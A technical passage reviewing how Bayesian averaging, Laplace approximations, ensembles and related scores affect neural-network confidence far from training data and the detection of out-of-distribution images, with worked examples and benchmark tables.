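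A few "confidence neurons", which have large weights but affect all the logits about equally, may partly explain the rise in overconfidence. In the original model, these neurons can increase the standard deviation that divides the features, which shrinks the gaps between logits. They can't do this in the modified model because its divisor is constant, and replacing their activity with its average had no effect on that model's loss. Baroni and colleagues suspect that other changes contributed too, because the rise seemed too large for these neurons alone to explain.

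## An averaged network far from its training data

Every posterior sample of a ReLU network is also a ReLU network, so Hein and colleagues' theorem applies to each one. Far enough from the training data, each sampled network assigns some class a probability close to 1. But that class may differ between samples, and averaging then spreads the probability over several classes.

### Counting the samples that choose each class

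Suppose five sampled networks sort photographs into cats, dogs and rabbits, and we multiply one photograph's pixel values by a growing number δ. Eventually three of the networks are nearly 100% confident in "cat" and the other two in "dog". The average approaches (0.6, 0.4, 0), and increasing δ further barely changes it.

In general, let k_θ(x) be the class whose logit has the steepest slope along the ray through x, once the network with weights θ has reached its last linear region. As δ grows, softmax gives this class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. The average over the posterior therefore approaches the posterior probability that class c has the steepest logit:

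p(y=c|δx,D) → P(k_θ(x) = c | D)

A point estimate puts all the posterior probability on one setting of the weights, so its confidence approaches 100%. Averaging over a wider posterior doesn't change this limit if every plausible setting gives the same class the steepest slope. The confidence falls to 1/C only if all C classes are equally likely to have the steepest slope. They are equally likely under a prior that treats the classes alike, but the training data usually make some classes more likely than others.

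With S samples, the limit for each class is the share of the samples that choose it. At least one sample must choose the leading class, so confidence cannot fall below 1/S, even with a thousand classes. An average of three networks is always at least 33% confident far from the data. The confidence is usually well above the minimum, because random choices rarely spread evenly. With ten equally likely classes, the figures are:

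| Number of samples | Lowest possible confidence | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 27.5% |
| 100 | 10% | about 15% |

Averaging logits would not lower confidence in this way. The average of several piecewise linear functions is also piecewise linear, so the theorem for a single network still applies, and confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. One network with a very steep logit for "dog" could outweigh four that favour "cat".

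### Two classes with Gaussian weights

Kristiadi and colleagues derived limits for two-class networks with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. The last-layer case is the simplest. The earlier layers are fixed and turn an input into features φ(x), and the gap between the two logits is w·φ(x), where the final weights w have mean μ and covariance Σ. In the last linear region along a ray, the features are δUx plus a constant, where the matrix U contains their slopes. For large δ, the gap therefore has

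mean ≈ δ μᵀUx and standard deviation ≈ δ √[(Ux)ᵀΣ(Ux)]

The mean and standard deviation of the gap both grow in proportion to δ, so their ratio r approaches a constant. The share of posterior samples with a positive gap approaches Φ(r), where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. If r is 1, the classifier's confidence approaches 84% as the input moves farther away. If r is 3, it approaches 99.9%, so averaging leaves the classifier almost certain.

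The theorems use the probit approximation instead of the exact average, which gives a limit of σ(r√(8/π)). This limit is 0.83 when the ratio r is 1 and 0.992 when it is 3. At a ratio of 3, the approximation gives the less likely class about six times the probability that the exact average does.

For a Gaussian over the last layer, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the approximate confidence in any direction has a limit of at most

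σ(‖μ‖ / √(π λ_min(Σ)/8))

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector, and λ_min(Σ), the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, is the variance in the direction where the posterior is narrowest. The bound is below 1 whenever this variance is positive.

Their theorem for a Gaussian over all the layers has the same form:

σ(‖u‖ / [s_min(J) √(π λ_min(Σ)/8)])

The vector u contains the slopes of the logit gap in the last region, and J describes how those slopes change with the weights. J's smallest singular value, s_min(J), is the smallest factor by which J can stretch a vector. This theorem also relies on the linear approximation to the network, which is exact only in the last-layer case. If the network has no constant terms, confidence rises towards its limit within the last region, so the bound in each theorem also holds at finite distances there.

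The bounds can be extremely loose. Suppose the last layer has 512 weights of size 0.1, so that ‖μ‖ is 2.26, and the smallest standard deviation is 0.01. The bound is then only about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ below 100%. To guarantee a limit of at most 90%, that standard deviation would have to be at least 73% of ‖μ‖. The actual limit for a particular input can be much lower than the bound, because its features may depend mostly on weights that the data leave uncertain.

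Widening the prior can lower confidence far from the training data, but only to a limited extent. If the training loss has curvature h in some direction, the Laplace variance in that direction cannot exceed 1/h, however large the prior variance. Confidence can therefore stay high on an unfamiliar input if the prediction depends mainly on weights that the training data determine well.

Kristiadi and colleagues also tried a Gaussian that did not come from Bayes' theorem and had the same variance in every direction. Its confidence far from the training data also levelled off below 100%, but its predictions near the training data did not reflect the structure of the data, whereas the Laplace approximation's did.

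### Tests on magnified noise

Kristiadi and colleagues first tested last-layer Laplace on two-class problems. They used the two hardest-to-distinguish classes from each of four image datasets and measured confidence on images of random noise with every pixel value multiplied by 100. The point estimates had an average confidence of at least 98.8%, while last-layer Laplace had between 50.6% and 67.5%. Last-layer Laplace's AUROC for separating noise from familiar images was between 93.6% and 99.8%.

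Average confidence on familiar images also fell, by 19 to 28 percentage points. For handwritten digits, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%. The predicted classes did not change, so the digit classifier was probably much too cautious.

The theorems do not cover more than two classes, but the counting argument does. For the multi-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied the noise by 2,000. They used 100 posterior samples for last-layer Laplace and 20 for the versions that cover all layers. The table gives average confidence on the noise, with the AUROC in brackets:

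| Training data | Point estimate | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Kronecker-factored Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100.0% (0.1%) | 99.9% (9.6%) | 84.9% (53.7%) | 55.6% (97.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% (10.9%) | 17.4% (100.0%) | 60.7% (89.6%) | 61.8% (87.6%) |
| House numbers | 98.7% (11.9%) | 27.5% (99.6%) | 60.8% (92.8%) | 62.4% (94.0%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% (2.8%) | 5.9% (99.9%) | 41.5% (84.2%) | 37.1% (84.2%) |

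The point estimates were usually more confident about the noise than about real images, which is why their AUROCs are far below 50%. Temperature scaling did not help; average confidence was still at least 98.4%.

The 17.4% confidence for CIFAR-10 is close to the 15% expected if 100 samples each chose one of ten classes at random. The classes must have been nearly equally likely to be chosen, and more samples would probably have brought confidence closer to 10%. The all-layer methods gave about 61%, which is about what would result if 12 of the 20 sampled networks chose the same class.

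Last-layer Laplace failed on MNIST because almost all the samples predicted the same class for each noise image. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the posterior variance was too small, perhaps because of the network's design or training. The Kronecker-factored version did much better with the same network. Deep kernel learning, which trains a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer, also did much better, at 58.6%.

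The improvement was much smaller on ordinary images from other datasets. The next table has the same format:

| Training data and unfamiliar images | Point estimate | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Kronecker-factored Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, letters | 82.3% (89.2%) | 70.2% (92.0%) | 54.5% (87.7%) | 58.7% (89.6%) |
| MNIST, clothing | 66.3% (97.4%) | 56.0% (98.2%) | 42.5% (96.3%) | 39.9% (98.6%) |
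| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 62.5% (95.8%) | 45.9% (96.4%) | 43.3% (95.5%) | 43.0% (94.8%) |
| CIFAR-10, scenes | 74.5% (91.9%) | 57.4% (92.7%) | 49.0% (92.8%) | 47.6% (92.2%) |
| House numbers, CIFAR-10 | 70.4% (95.4%) | 43.4% (97.2%) | 38.0% (97.6%) | 41.2% (97.5%) |
| House numbers, scenes | 71.7% (95.5%) | 44.3% (97.3%) | 39.5% (97.5%) | 42.0% (97.5%) |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 53.5% (78.8%) | 42.7% (80.4%) | 46.0% (79.6%) | 41.4% (80.1%) |
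| CIFAR-100, scenes | 50.7% (81.0%) | 39.8% (82.6%) | 43.5% (81.5%) | 39.7% (81.6%) |

Last-layer Laplace lowered confidence on these images by 10 to 27 points, but raised the AUROC by only 0.6 to 2.8. Confidence on familiar images fell too, from 97.1% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, and the ranking of familiar and unfamiliar images changed little. The diagonal version had a lower AUROC than the point estimate in three of the eight rows, and the Kronecker-factored version did in one, so Kristiadi and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they conclude that all the Bayesian methods improved detection.

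Another of their tests shows that the far-away limit implies little about valid images. They started from noise images of normal brightness and changed each pixel by up to 0.3, searching for changes that made the point estimate more confident. The altered images were still valid, and last-layer Laplace's confidence on them was 99.7% for CIFAR-10. When the same search started from noise magnified 2,000 times, last-layer Laplace's confidence remained at 17.4%.

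Averaging can also be combined with training on noise. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET, which penalises confident predictions near noise images, was 100% confident on magnified noise. Last-layer Laplace reduced this to 16.0%, but confidence stayed at 100% for the MNIST network trained with ACET.

### Tuning the prior on noise

The results also depend on how Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance σ₀². They minimised

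−(1/m) Σ_i log p(y_i|x_i,D) − (λ/m) Σ_i H[p(y|x̃_i,D)]

The first term is the cross-entropy on m labelled validation images x_i. The second rewards high entropy on m noise images x̃_i, with weight λ = 0.25.

The tuning noise was the same kind as the test noise, but the test noise was 2,000 times brighter. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying an image by 2,000 multiplies every logit by 2,000, so each sampled network still gives the same class the highest probability. Real networks have constant terms, but tuning for disagreement on ordinary noise should still produce a good deal of disagreement on magnified noise. The 17.4% is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of distant input, or about a posterior whose prior was not tuned this way. The MNIST result shows that this tuning can fail even on the noise it targets.

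Tuning a model on its training data alone can leave it overconfident far from that data. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) illustrates this with a regression network fitted to three points. Choosing a parameter α by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training data averaged over the weights, made the model overconfident away from the three points. Raising α above this value increased the uncertainty there but did not significantly change the predicted variance at the training points. The proposed method therefore adjusts α separately after the usual optimisation.

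The same example shows that extrapolation can also happen between training points. It happens when the last layer's features for a new input lie outside the space that the training features span, even if the input itself lies between two training inputs.

### Variance that grows faster than the mean

With a Gaussian posterior, the averaged network's confidence levels off above 1/C, where C is the number of classes, because the logits' means and standard deviations grow at the same rate far from the training data. In a follow-up paper, Kristiadi and colleagues add a second source of uncertainty whose standard deviation grows faster than the means.

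The idea is to add infinitely many ReLU units that switch on one after another as the input moves outwards. Take a single input x above zero, and place K units of the form max(0, x − c_i) at equal intervals between 0 and some distant point c_max. Give each an independent random weight with variance σ²c_max/K. Only the units with c_i below x contribute, and as K grows, the variance of their weighted sum becomes

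σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3

Beyond c_max no more units switch on, and the variance eventually grows only as x². An ordinary network has finitely many units, so this is also how its variance behaves. Letting c_max go to infinity keeps the growth cubic everywhere. Kristiadi and colleagues add mirror-image units for negative inputs and, for an input with N dimensions, average the variances:

k(x) = (σ²/3N) Σ_i |x_i|³

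The inputs are averaged rather than multiplied so that one large value can raise the uncertainty even if another is zero.

Each class's logit then receives independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance k(x), which leaves the mean logits unchanged. Along a ray, the mean logits grow in proportion to δ, while the standard deviation of the noise grows as δ^1.5, so the ratio of mean to standard deviation shrinks as 1/√δ.

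Suppose a two-class network has a logit gap with mean 0.5δ and standard deviation 0.25δ, and the extension adds a variance of 0.001δ³ to the gap. With the probit formula, the confidences are:

| δ | Point estimate | Gaussian posterior | With cubic variance added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.2% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 93.6% | 92.8% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 96.1% | 68.4% |
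| 10,000 | 100.0% | 96.1% | 56.3% |

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that confidence approaches 1/C for every nonzero input and any number of classes. Their proof uses the linear approximation and the multi-class probit formula, but the counting argument gives the same limit for the exact average. The added noise eventually far exceeds the gaps between the network's own logits. Because the noise has the same distribution for every class, each class is then equally likely to have the largest logit.

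Methods without a posterior can also avoid extreme confidence far from the training data. Meinke and Hein's mixture with a uniform distribution also reaches 1/C, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the same problem for single networks. The cubic extension has the advantage of working on an already trained Bayesian network without retraining. If the training data are centred and scaled to lie close to zero, k is negligible there and the original predictions hardly change.

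The drawback is that k is also small for realistic unfamiliar images, whose pixels are in the same range as those of familiar ones. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore apply the formula to the features in each hidden layer as well, where two images with similar pixel values may be far apart. Each prediction takes five steps:

1. Run the trained network once and record the features at every layer.
2. Standardise the features using their training means and standard deviations, then add up the values of k for all layers.
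3. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior and compute the logits.
4. Add independent Gaussian noise with the variance from step 2 to each logit, and apply softmax.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each sample, and average the probabilities.

The extra computation is small, since only the first step needs another run of the network. They tuned a separate σ² for each layer, either on validation images alone or on validation images and noise together. The noise this time was shuffled and blurred training images, like those Hein and colleagues used.

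The test of the extension far from the data used ten samples per prediction and noise magnified 2,000 times. On CIFAR-10, the extension lowered average confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% for Kronecker-factored Laplace and from 63.5% to 29.3% for SWAG. On house numbers, both methods ended at 27.5%. When ten choices are made at random among ten classes, the most frequent class receives 27.5% of them on average, so the gap from the ideal 10% probably came from the small number of samples.

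On unmagnified images, the improvement depended heavily on the tuning. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that pass the threshold accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 images:

| Unfamiliar images | Point estimate | Last-layer Laplace | Extension, tuned on validation images | Extension, also tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 29.3% | 24.8% | 25.1% | 23.3% |
| Scenes | 52.7% | 44.1% | 42.9% | 40.0% |
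| CIFAR-100 | 61.5% | 58.2% | 58.2% | 54.7% |
| Clothing, in greyscale | 45.3% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 16.4% |
| Random noise | 26.2% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 1.7% |

Tuning on validation images alone made little difference. Adding noise to the tuning helped with all five sets, especially the greyscale clothing, but it raised the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.6% to 12.5%. The classifier had become underconfident, with an average confidence of 85.9% and an accuracy of 94.3%.

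Even when tuned on validation images alone, the extension reduced the share of noise images that the digit classifier accepted from 99.7% to zero. The share of handwritten letters accepted fell only from 23.3% to 21.9%, which suggests that the features of many letters are close to those of digits.

Kristiadi and colleagues attribute the trade-off between detection and calibration to the small number of tuning parameters. With only one σ² per layer, the variance cannot be large for unfamiliar images and small for familiar ones close to them. Tuning on a varied collection of small photographs, which resemble the CIFAR-10 images more than noise does, raised the calibration error further, to 20.3%.

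### A fixed score need not be a low one

Ulmer and Cinà are much more pessimistic about averaged ReLU networks. They study inputs in which one feature grows without limit while the others stay the same, as when one measurement in a patient's record is wildly wrong. Assuming that every logit has a nonzero slope in every feature in each network's last linear region, they prove that the averaged probabilities stop responding to small changes in the input, and that the largest probability, the entropy, the variance between samples and the mutual information settle at fixed values. They conclude that none of these four scores can reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs.

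The fixed values follow from the counting argument. If half the sampled networks predict one class, 30% another and 20% a third, the largest averaged probability is 50% and the entropy is 1.03. Each network gives its predicted class a probability of 1, so its own entropy is zero and the mutual information is also 1.03. Switching from confidence to mutual information does not avoid the problem, because both scores indicate complete certainty if all the networks predict the same class.

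As the faulty blood pressure reading increases, the classifier's confidence also approaches the same limit for every patient, unless logits tie for fastest growth. With fixed weights, changing the other measurements can shift a ReLU network's logits only by a limited amount, so it does not change which logit grows fastest.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrate their theorem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions where the uncertainty score stayed constant. These regions were less obvious for an "anchored" ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. Uncertainty varied mostly along the boundaries between classes, where a small change in the input can still change the prediction. This is consistent with the theorem, because moving along one axis eventually leads away from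 a slanted boundary.

These results are compatible with those of Kristiadi and colleagues, since both describe confidence that levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues emphasise that the level is below 100%, while Ulmer and Cinà emphasise that confidence stops falling. Detecting unfamiliar inputs depends on whether the level is lower than the confidence on familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace had an average confidence of 17.4% on magnified noise and 92.8% on familiar images, and separated them almost perfectly. On MNIST, the averages were 99.9% on noise and 98.4% on familiar images, and detection was far worse than chance.

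Convergence to a fixed score does not prove that detection must fail, because the cubic extension also makes confidence converge, but to 1/C, the best possible value for detection. Ulmer and Cinà have a stronger case about reliability, because an ordinary Gaussian posterior does not guarantee low confidence in every direction, and the bounds Kristiadi and colleagues prove can be almost 100%.

Ulmer and Cinà list the Bayesian approach of Kristiadi and colleagues among the possible remedies, but they leave open how the fixed level relates to the diversity of the networks. For the largest probability, the level follows from the counting argument. Far enough from the training data, it is the share of the networks that predict the most popular class. Networks can therefore differ greatly in their weights without lowering confidence, provided the same class has the steepest logit in every network.

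## Detecting realistic unfamiliar inputs

A simple check on the range of pixel values would catch magnified noise. An ordinary photograph of something outside the known classes is harder to detect. Suppose a classifier trained only on horses, cats and dogs is given a photograph of a zebra. Body shape already separates the training horses from the cats and dogs, so training does little to make a network respond to stripes. If every network sampled from the posterior computes the features of a horse from the zebra photograph, averaging can't help. Three samples might give "horse" probabilities of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.95, so the averaged classifier would still be about 95% confident.

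The zebra is a "near" unfamiliar input. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs, counts images as near if they differ from the training data only in belonging to new classes, and as far if they also look obviously different. In *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers with CIFAR-100 and another set of small object photographs as near inputs, and with handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far inputs. They removed more than 2,500 images whose content overlapped with the known classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for this grouping, so for ImageNet they called a dataset near if existing methods did badly on it.

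### How much the samples disagree

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software library with a large benchmark, tested how well the drop in confidence caused by averaging detects new classes. This drop is zero when the networks all choose the same class. The table compares its AUROC with that of mutual information, which also responds to smaller differences between the networks:

| Classifier | Unfamiliar images | Drop in confidence | Mutual information |
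|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 79.9% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble of ten, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 60.8% | 83.8% |
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 63.3% | 89.8% |
| Ensemble of ten, ImageNet | SSB-hard (near) | 66.3% | 71.7% |
| Ensemble of ten, ImageNet | iNaturalist (far) | 75.3% | 81.5% |

SSB-hard contains classes that are easy to confuse with those of ImageNet, and iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species.

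Hofman and colleagues attribute the low figures to the networks choosing the same class for most images, familiar or not. This is too strong for the CIFAR-10 ensemble. If the networks agree on the top class for a share a of the unfamiliar images, those images score zero and can at best tie with familiar ones, so the AUROC is at most 1 − a/2. An AUROC of 79.9% therefore implies that the ten networks disagreed on at least 60% of the CIFAR-100 images. For dropout, the minimum is only 22%. Even when the networks disagree, the effect can be small, since the confidence falls by at most 10 percentage points if one network out of ten chooses another class.

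Sharing features can remove almost all the disagreement between members. The benchmark's "subensemble" trains ten final layers on top of one shared network. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information had an AUROC of 50.2% on near images and 49.8% on far ones, no better than chance. Fitting a final layer to fixed features is a convex problem, so the ten layers probably ended up nearly identical. Last-layer Laplace also shares its features but samples the final weights from an approximate posterior, and it did somewhat better than a point estimate in the earlier tests.

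Training networks to disagree on inputs unlike the training data does not clearly improve detection either. DARE, one method in the benchmark, trains ten networks to have weights as large as possible while still fitting the training data, which should make their predictions diverge elsewhere. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 87.9% for near images and 91.4% for far ones, slightly below the ordinary ensemble's 90.1% and 92.8%.

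### Would exact inference help?

All these methods only approximate the posterior. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that exact inference would not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) develop the argument further in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*.

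They start with a thought experiment in which only two functions, g and h, are possible, and their outputs differ for every input. If g generated the training data, a few examples rule out h. The posterior then puts all its probability on g, so no uncertainty about the function remains, even on inputs unlike any of the examples.

Neural networks can represent far more than two functions, so many usually remain plausible after training. Whether those functions differ on a new input depends on the prior over functions, which comes from the network's architecture and the prior over its weights. Bayes' theorem doesn't require them to differ there.

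Gaussian processes make this easy to see, because their posteriors are exact in regression. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the prior covariance between a function's values at two inputs. After training on inputs x_1, …, x_n, the variance at a new input x* is

σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ_i β_i(x*) k(x*, x_i)

where the coefficients β_i depend on the new input and the training inputs. The RBF kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), shrinks with distance. With one training point, l = 1 and a noise variance of 0.02, the variance is 0.02 at the training point, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and over 0.999 at a distance of 3. The uncertainty is high everywhere except near the data, which is what a detector needs.

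Now suppose the prior allows only straight lines through the origin, with a prior variance of 1 for the slope, and the training point is at x = 2. The posterior variance is 0.02 at the training point but 0.005 at x = 1, where there is no data. Inference is exact in both cases, and only the prior over functions has changed.

An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior over its weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning found that the ReLU kernel does not track the distance between inputs, and that its prior variance varies across the input space. ReLU networks trained on points from two concentric rings did not become very uncertain in the empty centre or in the gap between the rings. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on finite networks gave similar results. Networks with cosine units, whose kernel resembles the RBF kernel, did much better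 on a simpler dataset with two clusters. In another experiment, two priors over the weights of the same network fitted the data about equally well but gave very different uncertainty away from the data.

The evidence from images is more mixed. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes to separate two handwritten digits, using 1,000 images and treating the labels as the numbers −1 and 1. They repeated this for five pairs of digits, and the table gives the average AUROC of the standard deviation:

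| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, l = 1 | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, l = 5 | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, l = 10 | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The ReLU kernel did as well as the RBF kernel, although it had looked much worse in two dimensions. D'Angelo and Henning point out that distance between pixel values is a poor measure of similarity, since some unfamiliar images are closer to the training set than some familiar test images. They also show a clothing image with much lower uncertainty than a familiar digit. But they chose the most extreme image of each kind, and an AUROC of 99.5% means such reversals are rare.

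The argument shows that exact inference is not guaranteed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but it does not show that exact inference detects unfamiliar images badly. The experiments are also small, and most use regression rather than classification.

D'Angelo and Henning argue that good generalisation can conflict with detecting unfamiliar inputs. They fitted noisy data from a sine wave with two kernels, one of which allowed only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had about half the other's error on new test data (0.014 against 0.029), but its predictions also stayed confident far outside the training range, because its prior implied that the pattern would continue. Similarly, a prior that treats coat patterns as irrelevant would help a classifier recognise horses of unusual colours, but would also make it more confident that a zebra is a horse.

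In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) give a partial counterexample in which exact Bayesian inference produced higher variance on out-of-distribution data, even after they controlled for observation noise. This is consistent with D'Angelo and Henning's argument, since they accept that some priors have this effect. Abe and colleagues' main result is less favourable to averaging, because the ensembles they tested did not behave like exact inference.

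### Does disagreement add anything?

Abe and colleagues measured a network's uncertainty as 1 − Σ_c p_c². For an averaged prediction, this equals the average uncertainty of the individual networks plus the variance of their probabilities. If two networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their averaged prediction has an uncertainty of 0.50, of which 0.18 is the networks' average uncertainty and 0.32 is the variance.

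In tests of ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, the variance among the networks' predictions was higher on shifted images than on familiar ones. But among images on which the individual networks were equally uncertain, the variance was almost the same for both kinds. The extra disagreement on shifted images therefore added little information beyond the individual networks' uncertainty.

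A larger network also improved results about as much as an ensemble did. An ensemble of four ResNet-18s and one wider network had the same squared error on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected version of it (0.210). Both improved on a single ResNet-18 for mostly the same images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.76. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a convenient way to improve classifiers, because it is not always easy to train one network that matches them. However, their shifted images all belonged to known classes, so the results are only indirect evidence about images from new classes.

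Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested new classes directly. They trained five ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and used nine sets of unfamiliar images. Besides scores based on probabilities, they tried the "energy", log Σ_c exp(z_c) with the sign reversed, which is close to minus the largest logit when one logit is well ahead. The table gives the AUROC:

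| Score | Similar ImageNet classes (near) | iNaturalist (far) | Mean of all nine sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, largest probability | 77.6% | 88.4% | 84.5% |
| Single network, entropy | 78.2% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Single network, energy | 76.0% | 90.8% | 88.6% |
| Ensemble, largest averaged probability | 79.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 79.7% | 91.1% | 88.2% |
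| Ensemble, average of the entropies | 79.8% | 91.7% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 77.9% | 82.0% | 83.5% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 77.6% | 92.4% | 90.2% |

Averaging improved detection using the largest probability by about two percentage points on both near and far images. But with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the averaged classifier still accepted 81% of near unfamiliar images, compared with 82% for a single network.

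The average of the members' entropies does not measure how much the members disagree, yet it detected unfamiliar images as well as the entropy of their average prediction did. Xia and Bouganis conclude that ensembles help because their members make different mistakes on this task, and averaging their scores cancels some of these mistakes. If so, any reasonable score should benefit from averaging, as energy did.

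Mutual information did worst because unfamiliar images often make every network uncertain, which limits how much their probabilities can differ. If two networks output (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), they choose different classes, but the mutual information is only 0.02. For (0.95, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.4), it is 0.10, even though both choose the first class. Mutual information did do best on one set of images, which were selected because they had made a network confident.

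### Recent comparisons

The results of Hofman and colleagues are kinder to disagreement. In the next table, the ensemble, Laplace, dropout and variational rows use mutual information. All figures are AUROCs averaged over three runs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 87.2% | 91.2% | 77.7% | 77.9% |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 87.4% | 91.9% | 78.8% | 80.3% |
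| Ensemble of ten | 90.1% | 92.8% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| Laplace | 86.8% | 90.1% | 78.5% | 82.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 83.8% | 89.4% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 82.8% | 83.5% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| Feature density | 89.9% | 93.5% | 68.1% | 79.8% |

The ensemble did better than the single network in every column, whereas in Xia and Bouganis's experiment mutual information usually did worse than a single network. The two ensembles did about equally well on iNaturalist, with AUROCs of 81.5% and 82.0%. Most of the contrast comes from the single networks, since Hofman and colleagues' network was much weaker on far images. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of known classes.

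On near images from ImageNet, temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble while using a tenth as many networks. Dropout and variational inference did worse than the single network on both kinds of CIFAR-10 test, so posterior samples alone are not enough to improve detection.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Of the two near sets, the ImageNet ensemble had an AUROC of 71.7% on SSB-hard and 84.9% on NINCO, a hand-checked collection from Bitterwolf and colleagues. The NINCO result is higher than the result on either far set, so near sets are not always harder than far ones.

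Detection also depends on how disagreement is measured. The "credal wrapper" uses the same ten networks as the ensemble, but takes the lowest and highest probability that any of them gives to each class. Its score is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions within those limits. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 91.8% for near images and 95.2% for far ones, and on ImageNet to 80.0% and 82.8%.

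Averaging may help more when training data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained on 5,000 images and drew 500 posterior samples. The digit column averages the AUROC over clothing and three sets of unfamiliar characters, and the last column averages house numbers, scenes and textures:

| Score | Digits | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
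|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, entropy | 79.4% | 82.7% | 93.0% |
| Single network, largest logit | 76.1% | 82.8% | 93.3% |
| Bayesian, entropy of the average | 95.6% | 83.4% | 93.8% |
| Bayesian, mutual information | 95.3% | 78.4% | 65.4% |
| Bayesian, largest averaged logit | 96.4% | 84.8% | 95.2% |

The gains on digits are very large, but some of the gain may come from the prior rather than from averaging, because Raina and Schmah tuned a prior for the Bayesian network and trained the single network without it. With only 500 training images, the Bayesian network was also more accurate, at 92.6% against 84.2%. On CIFAR-10, where both networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, averaging improved detection by entropy by less than one point. Mutual information did very badly on the far images, perhaps because the pretrained prior kept the posterior samples too similar.

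### Logits and distances between features

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. For example, logits of (12, 4, 2) and (5, −3, −5) give the same probabilities, with a confidence above 99.9%, but the largest logit is 12 in the first case and 5 in the second. If unfamiliar images activate a network's features more weakly, the largest logit can drop while the largest probability stays high.

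The cross-entropy loss does not depend on this level either, which may partly explain why logit scores are inconsistent. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, energy detected textures much better than the largest probability did (92.9% against 87.0% for single networks), but it did worse on similar ImageNet classes.

Raina and Schmah average the logits over the posterior and use the largest as the score. Disagreement about the top class lowers this score by the same inequality that applies to averaged probabilities. The score beat the single network's largest logit on every set of unfamiliar images in the table.

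Distance scores use more of the network's output. A simple one measures how far an image's logits are from those of its k-th nearest training image. Raina and Schmah add the distance to the nearest class and subtract the average distance to the other classes, so an image also counts as more unfamiliar if it is almost as close to several other classes as to the nearest one. On digits, this raised the single network's average AUROC from 92.2% to 94.0%, and the Bayesian network's from 92.5% to 96.4%. The single network's distance score came close to the Bayesian network's entropy score (95.6%) without using posterior samples.

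Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), the feature-density method in Hofman and colleagues' table, fits a Gaussian to each class's features and flags images whose features have low density. It also constrains the network during training so that distances between features reflect distances between inputs. It needs only one network, and on CIFAR-10 it did about as well as the ensemble of ten. On near images from ImageNet, however, its AUROC was almost ten points below the ordinary network's.

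A feature-distance score can detect a zebra that every network classifies as a horse if the zebra's features are unusual for a horse. If training has removed every feature that distinguishes the two, the score fails for the same reason as averaging. No method was best in all of these comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues found the same among nearly 40 methods.

### Unknown classes and ordinary errors

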